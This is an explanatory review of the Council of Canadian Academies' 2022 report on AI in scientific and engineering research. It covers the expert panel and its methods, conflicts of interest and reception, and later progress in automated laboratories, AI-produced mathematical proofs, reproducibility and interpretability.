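# "Leaps and Boundaries": the Council of Canadian Academies' 2022 report on AI in science and engineering

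## Who asked for the report, who wrote it and how it was received

The Council of Canadian Academies published *Leaps and Boundaries*, a report on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in scientific and engineering research in Canada, on 10 May 2022. A panel of nine experts wrote it at the request of the National Research Council of Canada, the federal government's research organisation. The panel examined what changes when researchers use AI to do parts of their work, and which legal, ethical and policy problems follow. Most commentary on responsible AI at the time dealt with uses that could infringe people's rights or privacy, and much less had been written about AI's use in research.

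### The council and its procedure

The Council of Canadian Academies (CCA) is a non-profit organisation that convenes experts to assess the evidence on scientific questions for policymakers. The Royal Society of Canada and the national academies of engineering and health sciences founded it. The CCA takes questions from sponsors, which may be governments at any level, companies, foundations or non-governmental organisations. It then selects a panel of experts, who volunteer their time and are supported by CCA staff. Outside reviewers comment on a draft in confidence. The CCA's board authorises publication only after a monitor acting on its behalf has checked that the panel gave those comments full and fair consideration. The reviewers do not endorse the conclusions or see the final draft, and the findings do not necessarily represent the sponsors' views.

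CCA panels do not make recommendations. In February 2026, Tijs Creutzberg, who was the CCA's director of assessments in 2022 and is now its president, told members of Parliament that panel members "do not advocate, make recommendations or represent political or sectoral interests" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research, *Evidence*, 2026). He said their job is to agree on what the evidence shows.

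*Leaps and Boundaries* follows the rule in form, since it contains findings and no numbered recommendations, but a reader could fairly take some of its statements as advice. The panel wrote that the use of AI would require an update to the federal funders' framework for responsible research conduct, that Canadian AI "will need to grow horizontally" beyond its existing strengths, and that regulatory reform "will be necessary" if scientists and engineers are to have some certainty. These statements come without deadlines or costs, and mostly without naming who should act, so it is difficult to tell later whether anyone followed them.

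### The question and its sponsors

The National Research Council had a practical reason to request the assessment, because in 2020 it had launched AI for Design, a programme that uses AI to boost scientific discovery and engineering design, as its *Harnessing the power of AI for global good* explains. The assessment was meant to examine the legal and social side of the same technology. Four other organisations supported the request. One was CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which leads the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy that the government launched in 2017. The others were Canada's three federal granting agencies, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC). The assessment was the CCA's first to be co-sponsored, as Research Money's *Council of Canadian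 Academies launches federally-supported projects to assess urgent scientific challenges* noted at the time.

The agreement ran from January 2020 to April 2022 and was worth $1,146,353, according to a federal funding record, National Research Council Canada's *Council of Canadian Academies assessments in support of NRC collaborative R&D programs*. That sum covered the AI report, a study of high-throughput networks and some work on cell and gene therapy.

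The sponsors' main question was which legal, regulatory, ethical, social and policy challenges arise from deploying AI "to enable scientific/engineering research design and discovery in Canada". They also asked three sub-questions. The first was how AI changes the practices, processes and outputs of science and engineering, including how to protect scientific integrity and what the implications are for society, ethics and knowledge itself. The second was which social and ethical matters, such as bias and sex or gender, individual researchers and their collaborations need to consider, and how to support present and future researchers in working ethically. The third was what policies were already in place in Canada and abroad.

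All the sponsors fund, conduct or coordinate research, so the panel was partly examining the organisations that had commissioned its work. This does not seem to have kept it from criticising them. The panel called for changes to the granting agencies' conduct framework and observed that the CIFAR-led strategy had concentrated heavily on research and talent, while more recent strategies abroad gave more weight to people and organisations outside research.

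### The panel

Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law and policy at the University of Ottawa, led the panel. Its members included B. Courtney Doagoo, a consultant at KPMG and a fellow of the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society. The humanities scholars were Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher and historian of science at the University of Exeter, and Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, who studies new media at Simon Fraser University. Raymond Spiteri is a computer scientist at the University of Saskatchewan. Ross King, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and the University of Cambridge, is known for building a robot scientist. Abhishek Gupta founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and Richard Isnor managed research at St. Francis Xavier University in Nova Scotia.

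The ninth member, Julien Billot, was chief executive of Scale AI, a Montréal organisation that applies AI to commercial products and supply chains as part of a federal programme of innovation "superclusters". It is unrelated to the American data company of the same name. The CCA also acknowledged a contribution from Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal.

The panel was weighted towards law, ethics and the study of science, and only a minority of its members built or programmed AI systems. This suited its task of assessing the consequences of AI. The panel was less suited to forecasting how the technology would develop, and for that it relied more on its few technical members and on outside reports.

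### How the panel worked

The panel met five times over eight months, always online because of the pandemic. It began its literature review in Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and used software that maps bibliographic data to help refine its search terms. Most of the papers it found were of little use because they dealt with the technical workings of AI or its effects on society at large, not its use in research. The panel therefore relied heavily on grey literature (policy documents, government publications and reports from non-profit organisations). It singled out a 2017 report on machine learning by the Royal Society, the British national academy of sciences, as a seminal source.

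The panel fairly described its review as "semi-structured". Its account of the method gives neither the keywords nor the number of papers found, so another team could not repeat the search. This is a modest fault in a policy assessment, though slightly awkward because the panel urges AI researchers to be more open about their methods.

Seven people reviewed the draft: Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University; Maya Medeiros, a lawyer and patent agent; Emanuele Ratti, a philosopher of science; Jason Edward Lewis, who co-directs a centre for Indigenous futures research at Concordia University; Fred Gault, an economist of innovation; Janna Rosales, who teaches in an engineering faculty; and Steven Berg, who runs a technology company.

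### Scope and terms

The panel declined to adopt a firm definition of AI, noting that people tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. For its deliberations it treated AI as "a collection of statistical and software techniques", together with the data they use and the social context in which they develop. Including the social context makes the people who label the data, and the communities where a system ends up, part of the subject from the start. But this description is imprecise, because it covers both a routine statistical classifier and a laboratory that runs itself, and a claim about "AI" that holds for one may fail for the other.

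Some narrower terms have settled meanings in the report:

- *Design and discovery* covers finding new knowledge and devising new materials, objects or processes.
- *Training data* are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns, in place of explicit instructions from a programmer.
- A *black box* is an AI system whose inputs and outputs are known but whose inner workings nobody understands.
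- *Interpretability*, or explainability, is people's ability to understand how a model works and why it gave a particular result.
- *Reproducibility* is the extent to which repeating a study gives consistent results. The panel used "replicability" for the same thing, while acknowledging that some disciplines distinguish the two.
- An *autonomous researcher*, also called a robot scientist or AI scientist, is a system of software and robots that forms hypotheses, tests them and interprets the results with little human input.

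The scope covered universities, companies and government laboratories, and both basic research and commercial development. It included basic biomedical research, and the social sciences where they face the same problems. It largely excluded health care, along with most health research with human participants, because other projects already covered them. The panel also said it did not fully cover AI in security. The report does have a short section on the security of AI systems themselves, and it discusses Health Canada's plans for testing new kinds of medical product, but it offers little guidance on diagnostic software or military research.

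### The seven findings

The panel grouped its results under seven headings, which in plain terms are these:

- AI can perform a growing variety of tasks in science and engineering.
- Its use creates new problems of knowledge, method and ethics for researchers.
- Canada's research system will have difficulty adapting the way it assesses research and researchers that use AI.
- Wider use risks perpetuating bias and discrimination, both within research and outside it.
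- There are likely to be effects on scientific jobs, public trust, the environment and cybersecurity.
- Technology is developing faster than the law, which leaves uncertainty over deployment and commercialisation.
- AI is pushing the disciplines towards closer collaboration, including with the humanities and social sciences.

At this level of generality the findings were hard to dispute even in 2022. Whatever can be tested lies in the chapters beneath them.

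### How far the evidence can be trusted

The panel often cites its own members. The reference list includes at least fifteen works they wrote or co-wrote: six by Scassa, five by King, three by Leonelli and one by Gupta. The chapter on law also draws repeatedly on four other scholars' contributions to *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada*, a 2021 book that Scassa co-edited. Much of the discussion of autonomous researchers relies on papers by King and by other scientists who share his aim.

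Four of the reviewers, Medeiros, Lewis, Cofone and Ratti, also wrote or co-wrote works that the report cites. The panel's argument that contracts can fill gaps in the law until legislators act rests mainly on a chapter by Medeiros and two colleagues.

Two institutional ties deserve more attention than the citations. Billot sat on a panel whose report describes Scale AI and its training programmes. The panel also wrote that the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy appeared to have met several of its aims, citing an impact assessment that CIFAR had published with the consultancy Accenture. CIFAR leads the strategy and was one of the report's supporters. The opening pages list each panel member's position but contain no statement of interests.

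However, the literature was small, as the failed database search showed, and a panel without King or Leonelli would still have had to cite them. Specialists could also judge which claims in the many policy documents were sound. Three of the seven reviewers have no work in the reference list, and the monitor provided some protection against the panel ignoring criticism. On the subject in which Billot had the most direct interest, the panel reported the views of both critics who thought Canada had concentrated its AI money in too few places and an architect of the supercluster programme who defended concentration.

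On balance, the overlap does little harm where the panel summarises statutes, court decisions or philosophical arguments, because anyone can check those. It matters more where the panel judges how well a Canadian programme has worked, so those passages need a second source.

### Reception

Research Money, a publication on Canadian science and innovation policy, covered the report on 8 June 2022. Its article, *Use it or lose it, says report on Canada's AI advantage* (Lowey, 2022), opened with a warning that Canada risked losing its competitive advantage unless it took "decisive steps", a phrase that appears in the Council of Canadian Academies' news release, *For better or worse*. The panel concluded more mildly that Canada may miss opportunities to spread AI beyond its main research centres if funders and universities do not adapt. Scassa told Lowey that "horizontal" growth meant expansion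 across the country and across disciplines. She also expected much greater use of AI in reviewing grant applications, and worried that it might mark down women who had taken maternity leave.

In November 2022 Scassa returned to the subject in an editorial for a science policy conference, *Who is Responsible for Governing AI for Science and Engineering?* (Scassa, 2022). She argued that no single institution or law could govern AI in these fields, and described the federal AI bill then before Parliament as important but insufficient. In her view, responsibility extends from national governments and international bodies to granting agencies, universities and scientists. She conceded that, for the time being, the questions were easier to raise than to answer.

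Evidence of official use is scarce. CIFAR's web page *Leaps and Boundaries* (2022) reproduces part of the summary, but CIFAR supported the project, so this was publicity more than uptake. There is no known published response from the National Research Council or the federal government. The minister's and president's messages in National Research Council Canada's *2021–22 Departmental Results Report* (2022) do not mention the assessment, although that reporting year ended before the CCA published it. The assessment may still have influenced officials through briefings, which the CCA offers on its reports and which need not leave a public record.

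The clearest later trace of the report is Creutzberg's appearance before the House of Commons science committee on 12 February 2026, during its study of AI. He presented "key findings from our recent work" without naming the 2022 report, but his remarks on AI in research follow it closely. He spoke of automated hypothesis generation and of AI "blurring the boundaries" among disciplines, which is the panel's own phrase. He also discussed the problems this blurring causes for funding and evaluation, who is responsible for research conduct, and the difficulty of naming an inventor when a machine makes the discovery. He was very likely drawing on *Leaps and Boundaries*, nearly four years after its publication.

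Creutzberg did not use the report when members asked broader questions. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Science and Research*, the Liberal member Jake Sawatzky asked what Canada needed to do to develop AI responsibly, and Creutzberg replied that the CCA had not explicitly taken this on. He could have pointed to the panel's lengthy discussion of responsible use within science and engineering, although it did not cover AI policy as a whole.

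## What the panel saw AI doing in research, and what AI has done since

When the panel met in 2021, researchers mostly used AI to analyze data. It sorted images into classes, predicted one quantity from others, or found groups in a set of measurements. The panel expected a larger change, in which AI would also suggest what to study, which experiments to run and what to build. In the report's second chapter, the panel bases its case on the idea that much of research is a search.

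### Research as a search

A scientist looking for an explanation can choose among many hypotheses, and an engineer designing a component among many materials, shapes and operating conditions. The number of options grows very quickly. If a design has *n* features and each can take *k* values, there are *k*ⁿ possible designs. Ten features with ten values each give ten billion designs, more than anyone can build and test. The Council of Canadian Academies report calls such problems "combinatorially explosive".

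AI narrows the search by replacing most of the tests with predictions. Researchers use data from tested designs to train a model to estimate how an untested design would perform. Because an estimate takes a fraction of a second and an experiment may take weeks, they can score very many candidates, make and measure only the most promising ones, and add the results to the training data before the next round. But predictions tend to be least reliable for designs unlike anything in the data, which are often the ones researchers most want to find.

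Materials science took up this approach early. Traditionally, a researcher changes one ingredient or temperature at a time and observes the effect, which is slow and can miss changes that matter only in combination. With a large database of known materials and their properties, the researcher can instead specify the property they need, such as good ion conduction in a solid for a battery, and the system searches for compositions that it predicts will have it. The researcher must still make the material, which the panel recognised as a separate difficulty.

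The panel gave examples from several other fields. In biology, AlphaFold, a system built by the company DeepMind, had predicted the three-dimensional structures of vast numbers of proteins by 2021. The panel noted in a footnote that these predictions help scientists form hypotheses but do not explain the physics of how proteins fold. In physics, AI had proposed unexpected layouts for experiments on quantum phenomena. The panel also mentioned AI-designed chemical procedures that went against decades of practice, although the study it cited is better known for its findings on biased training data.

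The panel's engineering example was the digital twin. Engineers fit sensors to a machine or production line and use the readings to keep a digital copy of it up to date. AI can then watch the data for faults, or simulate a change on the copy before anyone makes it on the real object. The search takes place almost entirely in software, so a bad guess wastes little time or material.

### The automated research cycle

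Prediction is only one part of research. The panel reproduced a diagram by Andrew Sparkes and colleagues that shows how a machine could carry out the rest as well. Sparkes had worked with Ross King, later a member of the panel, on a robot scientist called Adam at Aberystwyth University in Wales. Adam's experiments on baker's yeast, which King's team published in 2009, follow the diagram closely:

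1. The cycle starts from a model of what scientists already know. Adam had a logical model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use.
2. The system generates hypotheses to fill gaps in the model. Adam's gaps were "orphan" enzymes. Biologists thought that yeast had an enzyme for a certain reaction, but did not know which gene encoded it. Adam used a general database of genes and proteins to propose candidates.
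3. It designs experiments to test the hypotheses. Adam selected yeast strains that lacked a candidate gene and chose metabolites to add to their growth medium. If the hypothesis was right, the added metabolite should affect the altered strain differently from normal yeast.
4. Robots run the experiments and record the observations. Adam took strains from a freezer, grew them in small wells and measured the density of each culture at least every half hour when busy with normal loads, for up to five days. It could start more than a thousand such experiments a day.
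5. Software analyses the results. Adam used statistical tests to decide whether a difference in growth was larger than chance would produce.
6. The system updates its model, and the next round of hypotheses starts from the new version.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 orphan enzymes, and its data supported 12 for which there was no earlier evidence. King's team searched the literature and found that other scientists had already established six of the remaining hypotheses. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. The team could therefore check the method against six known answers, and Adam's results were statistically significant for five of them.

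The team also checked some of the work by hand. Adam had linked three genes to an enzyme that fungi use to make lysine, an amino acid. The researchers purified the proteins these genes encode, and all three showed the expected activity. The result helped explain a puzzle about 50 years old, though King's team described the new knowledge as modest.

Once the equipment was in place, the cycle itself needed no human thought, but the work before and after it took a good deal. According to the University of Cambridge, the biologist Stephen Oliver and a colleague helped to build the yeast model, designed the basic format of the experiments, and then worked out why human scientists had missed the connections that Adam found. Adam could run alone for a few days, but it was fragile, and its makers advised keeping a technician nearby. Every hypothesis it tested had the same form: that a certain gene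 encodes a certain enzyme. Adam therefore showed that a machine could complete the cycle in an area where people had already decided what form the questions and experiments would take.

### What the panel thought AI lacked

More than a decade later, the panel still saw four main limits. AI tools lacked autonomy, and their achievements had required substantial human input. People had to adapt a system for each new task. The tools had little capacity for abstraction. They also struggled to give the scientific reasoning behind a discovery, as with AlphaFold.

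The panel was nevertheless confident that AI would come to have a role in discovery equal to or larger than that of humans, and wrote that the question was "how quickly?" It also called fully autonomous research "far from the present-day capabilities of AI systems". The two statements are compatible, since the second describes only AI in 2022. But they don't indicate whether the change would take five years or fifty, which gives a funding agency or university very little to plan with.

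The only date in this part of the report is 2050, which comes from the Turing Nobel Challenge. This international effort, launched in the United Kingdom, aims to create an AI scientist by that year that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The system should have expert knowledge, pose worthwhile research questions, form hypotheses, devise the experiments and explain the results to people. The panel also cited a Japanese government programme to build AI-powered robots that make scientific discoveries. Both are goals set by people who want such systems to exist, so they are not very useful as forecasts.

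The prize is an imperfect test. In 2024, half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for AlphaFold. The committee rewarded two people for building an important scientific tool, but that tool does not choose its own questions.

The panel wrote little in this chapter about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In a few sentences, it mentioned tools that summarise research articles and wrote that extensions of language tools "might eventually" produce computer code from written prompts. The work it cited for this, by Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, had described a model that already did so in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about six months after the report came out. It would be harsh to blame the panel for not predicting the release, but the omission matters because language models weakened the second of the panel's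 limits in particular, since a person can give the same model a new task by describing it.

### Progress in mathematics and software

In mathematics, the panel's example was AI that suggests conjectures, which mathematicians would then try to prove. By 2026, AI was producing proofs itself. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

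The model thus made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, a low rate for a tool but remarkable for open research problems, especially with so little guidance. The following month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The panel's remarks about limited autonomy and abstraction no longer describe AI in this field. However, people still chose the problems, and choosing good ones was part of the 2050 challenge for an AI scientist.

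Progress in software is easier to measure, because AI companies track how their own staff use the technology. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks completed by its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with task length measured by how long a person would take. The estimates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not research as a whole. Researchers may also have begun to delegate harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the increase understates the progress.

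The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks monitoring a model's training, but failed in 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers its users. The work can also be expensive. Some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 of computing in a day.

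Outside measurements show a similar trend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. It had been about an hour in March 2025. On a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours.

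Both fields suit AI because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program within minutes or hours, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. An AI system can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. In a laboratory, each attempt uses up materials and machine time, and sometimes requires cleanup.

### Automated laboratories

Canada has invested heavily in this part of research. The panel mentioned the Acceleration Consortium, which the University of Toronto launched in 2021 to find new materials using AI and laboratory automation. *University of Toronto gets nearly $200M for AI-driven labs* (Reevely, 2023) reports that the consortium received $199.5 million in federal money two years later for "self-driving labs". A self-driving lab runs experiments automatically and uses each result to choose the next one, much as Adam did. In June 2026 the University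 of Toronto (2026) announced a partnership with the Structural Genomics Consortium to apply the same methods to early drug discovery.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who are researchers in the consortium, observed in *Self-Building Labs* that existing laboratories of this kind can run only the procedures for which engineers built them. A new kind of experiment usually requires specialists to connect new instruments, write new software and test everything again. Even moving a piece of equipment can disrupt a procedure that used to work. The panel's point about transfer between tasks still holds for laboratory hardware, four years after language models began to overcome that limitation in software.

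They propose a laboratory in which AI agents do this engineering. The agents build a digital twin of the room from photographs and equipment manuals, work out which skills the robots lack, and practise them in simulation. Because a simulation is never exact, they then refine the skills on the real robots, using cameras and force sensors. Carrying a plate across the room usually works at once, but gripping it or sliding it into an instrument requires precision of a millimetre or less. One of the hardest tasks was opening the drawer of a chemical analyser designed for human hands.

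The agents also reasoned too slowly for chemistry. Once a procedure worked reliably, the system saved it as an ordinary program that ran without the agent unless something unexpected happened.

In the main demonstration, Bai and colleagues had the system make cadmium sulphide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light strikes them. A person supplied the initial information and approved the plan. The system then sent 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot, moved a plate of 96 wells between instruments in 19 robotic stages, and measured the wells for eight hours at 60 °C. The glow at the chosen wavelength was strongest in the least acidic mixtures. The engineering is impressive and goes well beyond Adam, which could do only one type of experiment. But the discovery is small, because the experiment varied three quantities with only 48 possible combinations, few enough to test every one.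 It is also too early to say how much labour the approach will save, since Bai and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether reusing the robots' skills reduces engineering effort and human intervention.

Other laboratories are also fast but still depend on people. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix, bake and analyse powders around the clock to find new materials, running experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots cannot always recover, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. Adam's makers advised keeping a technician nearby in 2009, whereas the A-Lab's students can respond from home.

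The A-Lab also shows the risk of relying on the machine's interpretation. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction.

Google ran into a smaller version of this problem in 2026, when its researchers let AI agents design molecules, test them on a liquid-handling robot and revise the designs. In one round the system appeared to have found a better molecule for detecting myoglobin, a protein found in muscle, but an added control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target at all. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google describes the system as a research prototype, and scientists still review its designs and supervise the robot, according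 to the Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*.

### How soon an AI scientist might come

The people building AI now expect the Nobel-level milestone much earlier than 2050. In Anthropic's October 2026 surveys, *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of the company's responding staff thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mainly over how fast it would improve. Anthropic's employees see new models before anyone else, but they also work for a company whose success depends on those models. The prediction already looks cautious in mathematics. To meet it with a discovery that depends on physical experiments, laboratories would have to improve far faster than they have since 2022.

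Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is consistent with the results from mathematics and laboratories.

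Their argument needs some adjustment for experimental science, where part of the delay comes from mechanical problems, such as jammed racks and awkward drawers, that institutional reform won't fix. But institutions still decide how many automated laboratories exist, who may use them and who employs the engineers that keep them running. Toronto's laboratories depended on a federal grant that arrived two years after the consortium's launch. A researcher with access to a leading AI model can attempt a new proof immediately, but to use a robot chemist they must first find an institution that has paid for one.

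## Whether AI's results can be trusted, and whether AI should judge research

Outside scientists questioned the A-Lab's new materials, and an added control experiment exposed Google's mistaken molecule. People found both problems because they could examine the work. The panel asked in its third chapter whether such checks still work when AI has done much of the research, and in its fourth whether AI should help decide which research gets funded.

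### Repeating a result

The panel started with AI research itself, because weak methods there can spread to every field that uses its tools. It cited a survey by Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues of papers from leading AI conferences between 2013 and 2016. Code was available for only about 8% of the papers, and test data for about a third.

Repeating an AI study often requires the data, the settings and a description of the computer as well as the code. A neural network, the type of model behind most recent AI, starts with random values for its internal connections and adjusts them during training. A number called the random seed fixes those starting values, so a different seed can produce a different model. Results also depend on the training data, the settings that researchers choose before training (hyperparameters), the hardware and the supporting software.

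Gundersen and colleagues distinguished three degrees of reproducibility:

- **Same code, setup and data.** The original researchers must share almost everything. Success shows only that the result recurs under the same narrow conditions.
- **Same data, but different code or a different setup.** Success shows that the result does not depend on one particular program or machine.
- **Different code, setup and data.** The new team needs only a clear description of the goal and method. Success is the strongest evidence, because a different route has led to the same result.

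This trade-off is awkward for funders and journals because the sharing they can most easily enforce supports the weakest kind of confirmation. Exact repetition is still useful, because if an independent attempt fails, the new team can run the original code to find out whether the first result was wrong or the two teams did different things.

Sharing has become much more common since that survey. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, including Gundersen, used language models to assess 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. They estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers were reproducible, up from 28% in 2014.

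That estimate is uncertain because nobody reran the experiments. Coakley and colleagues assumed that 86% of papers with open code and data are reproducible, and 33% of those with open data only. These rates come from an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers with code and data, and five of fifteen with data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers had open code and data and 27% had open data only, so the estimate is 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%, or about 64%.

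The code that a paper links to can also be missing. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, used software to follow the links in papers from five conferences, three of which Coakley and colleagues had also covered. In 2025, between 41% and 51% of accepted papers had code for training or testing the model, depending on the conference. Some links were dead, and others led to a page with only a short introductory file.

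The counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues mostly show a small decline in 2025, though they describe it as marked. The share fell by one or two percentage points at three conferences, rose slightly at another, and fell by seven points at one that meets every two years. The share with training code, which readers need to rebuild a model from scratch, fell more. At NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, it dropped from 47% of accepted papers to 36%, although there were also many more links that the software could not open that year.

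The panel hoped that conferences would encourage openness, and gave the NeurIPS disclosure checklist as an example. The checklist seems to have had little effect on how often papers shared code. According to Coakley and colleagues, the share of NeurIPS papers with open code grew by about five percentage points a year both before and after the checklist was introduced in 2019. But the share describing the hardware grew by less than one point a year before the checklist and by almost twelve after it. Checklists may work best for details that researchers can easily supply but had not thought to mention.

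Fields that apply AI can be much further behind in sharing code. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) looked at papers citing either of two reporting guidelines for medical prediction models, and found that only 74 of the 468 published in 2025 shared code. The panel rightly warned against imposing one standard of reproducibility on every discipline, since some work, such as excavating a unique fossil, can't be repeated. But that doesn't justify withholding the code used to analyse the fossil.

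### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers can repeat a result perfectly and still be wrong. The panel's clearest example is an image classifier studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019. It performed well on a widely used collection of pictures of boats, aeroplanes, horses and other objects. But they found that it identified horses partly by a source watermark on many of the horse pictures, and aeroplanes partly by a patterned border. Researchers could not have detected this from its score alone, and the classifier would presumably do worse on horse pictures from other sources.

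Jia and colleagues (2019) found that a model trained on randomly chosen chemical reactions predicted outcomes better than one trained on a larger set of reactions that people had selected. Chemists favour popular ingredients and familiar conditions, which appear repeatedly in publications, so the larger set did not represent the full range of possible reactions well.

The same skew would affect the automated searches that the panel hoped would speed up discovery, if their models learn from published experiments. Automated laboratories could help by running some randomly chosen experiments, including ones that no chemist would expect to work.

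"Bias" in these examples means a skew in the data, which the panel distinguished from discrimination against groups of people. The panel also pointed out that every learning system needs some bias, because a model must make assumptions about its data to make predictions about new cases.

### Black boxes and the Riemann hypothesis

The panel saw many reasons to prefer models that people can interpret. The main one was that science ultimately aims at explanation and understanding. Knowing why a compound works is often more useful than correctly predicting that it will, because the reason may lead to other compounds. Interpretable models also make spurious correlations easier to notice and correct.

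The panel wrote that such correlations may be "next to impossible" to identify in a black box. But in the panel's own example, Lapuschkin and colleagues found the watermark by analysing a black box after training, which suggests that after-the-fact explanations can sometimes reveal them.

Requiring AI systems to be interpretable might make them less accurate, because some of the most accurate systems are also the hardest to explain. Rudin and Radin (2019) deny that this trade-off is necessary. They reviewed interpretable systems in criminal justice, health care and computer vision that were at least as accurate as black boxes. These examples refute the claim that interpretability always reduces accuracy, but they don't guarantee that every scientific problem has a good interpretable model. AlphaFold is useful even though its predictions do not explain how proteins fold, and the panel accepted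 that accuracy alone is sometimes enough for progress.

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a harder case for the panel's argument. Levent Alpöge released it without a readable paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

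A computer check can mislead if the code proves the wrong statement or exploits a fault in the checking software. The Lean and Mathlib communities ruled out both in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement, which came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

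In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that separate checks on computers at the University of Waterloo in Ontario also found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, which passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. They also released a "readable" edition that is about four times as long.

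The panel worried that a lack of explanation could undermine the credibility of machine-generated findings. In this case, however, mathematicians can be confident in the result long before they understand it. Anyone can inspect each step of the proof, so it is not a black box in the usual sense, but people may be unable to take in the process as a whole. That makes it closer to what the panel, borrowing a term from Humphreys, called "epistemically opaque."

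Rubinstein has begun work on an explanation, using three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. As of 22 November the guide was unfinished, and its argument depended on thirteen intermediate hypotheses that it did not prove.

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. A chemist who doubts an unexplained prediction has to run more experiments, so the panel's case for interpretability is stronger in those sciences. Even in mathematics, Lean checks only the code. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying another AI result did not correspond to the written proof, so the computer had never checked the argument people would read.

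Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of unsolved problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve important ones. But they regard solutions as a means to understanding, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). They fear that a rush of true-or-false answers will crowd out the slower work of developing ideas, crediting earlier authors and training students. More than 7,000 people signed their statement within a week, as Proofs and Prompts noted in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

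In one of those responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding changes over time. His example was the classification of finite simple groups, a proof thousands of pages long that no individual can fully absorb. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because the mathematicians who wrote each part of that proof could explain it, whereas much of the explaining of the Riemann proof comes afterwards. Rubinstein's guide gives Nguyen some support, since AI is also helping to explain the proof.

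### Consent and harm to society

Research with human participants normally depends on informed consent, which means that people know about a study and agree to take part. To show how large-scale data complicates this, the panel cited an experiment that researchers at Facebook and Cornell University published in 2014. They altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users to see whether this changed the emotional tone of the users' own posts. None of the users knew about the experiment or had directly consented to it. The researchers relied instead on Facebook's general data policy.

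Critics objected to the lack of consent, but more than 30 ethicists signed a response defending the study. They argued that it did not violate privacy, added little or no risk, and differed little from Facebook's routine changes to the feed. Asking for consent might also have biased the results. They warned that unwarranted criticism could lead companies to run similar studies in secret. But they agreed that the study should have had approval from an ethics board. The panel disclosed in a footnote that one signatory was Eric Meslin, the CCA's president when the report came out.

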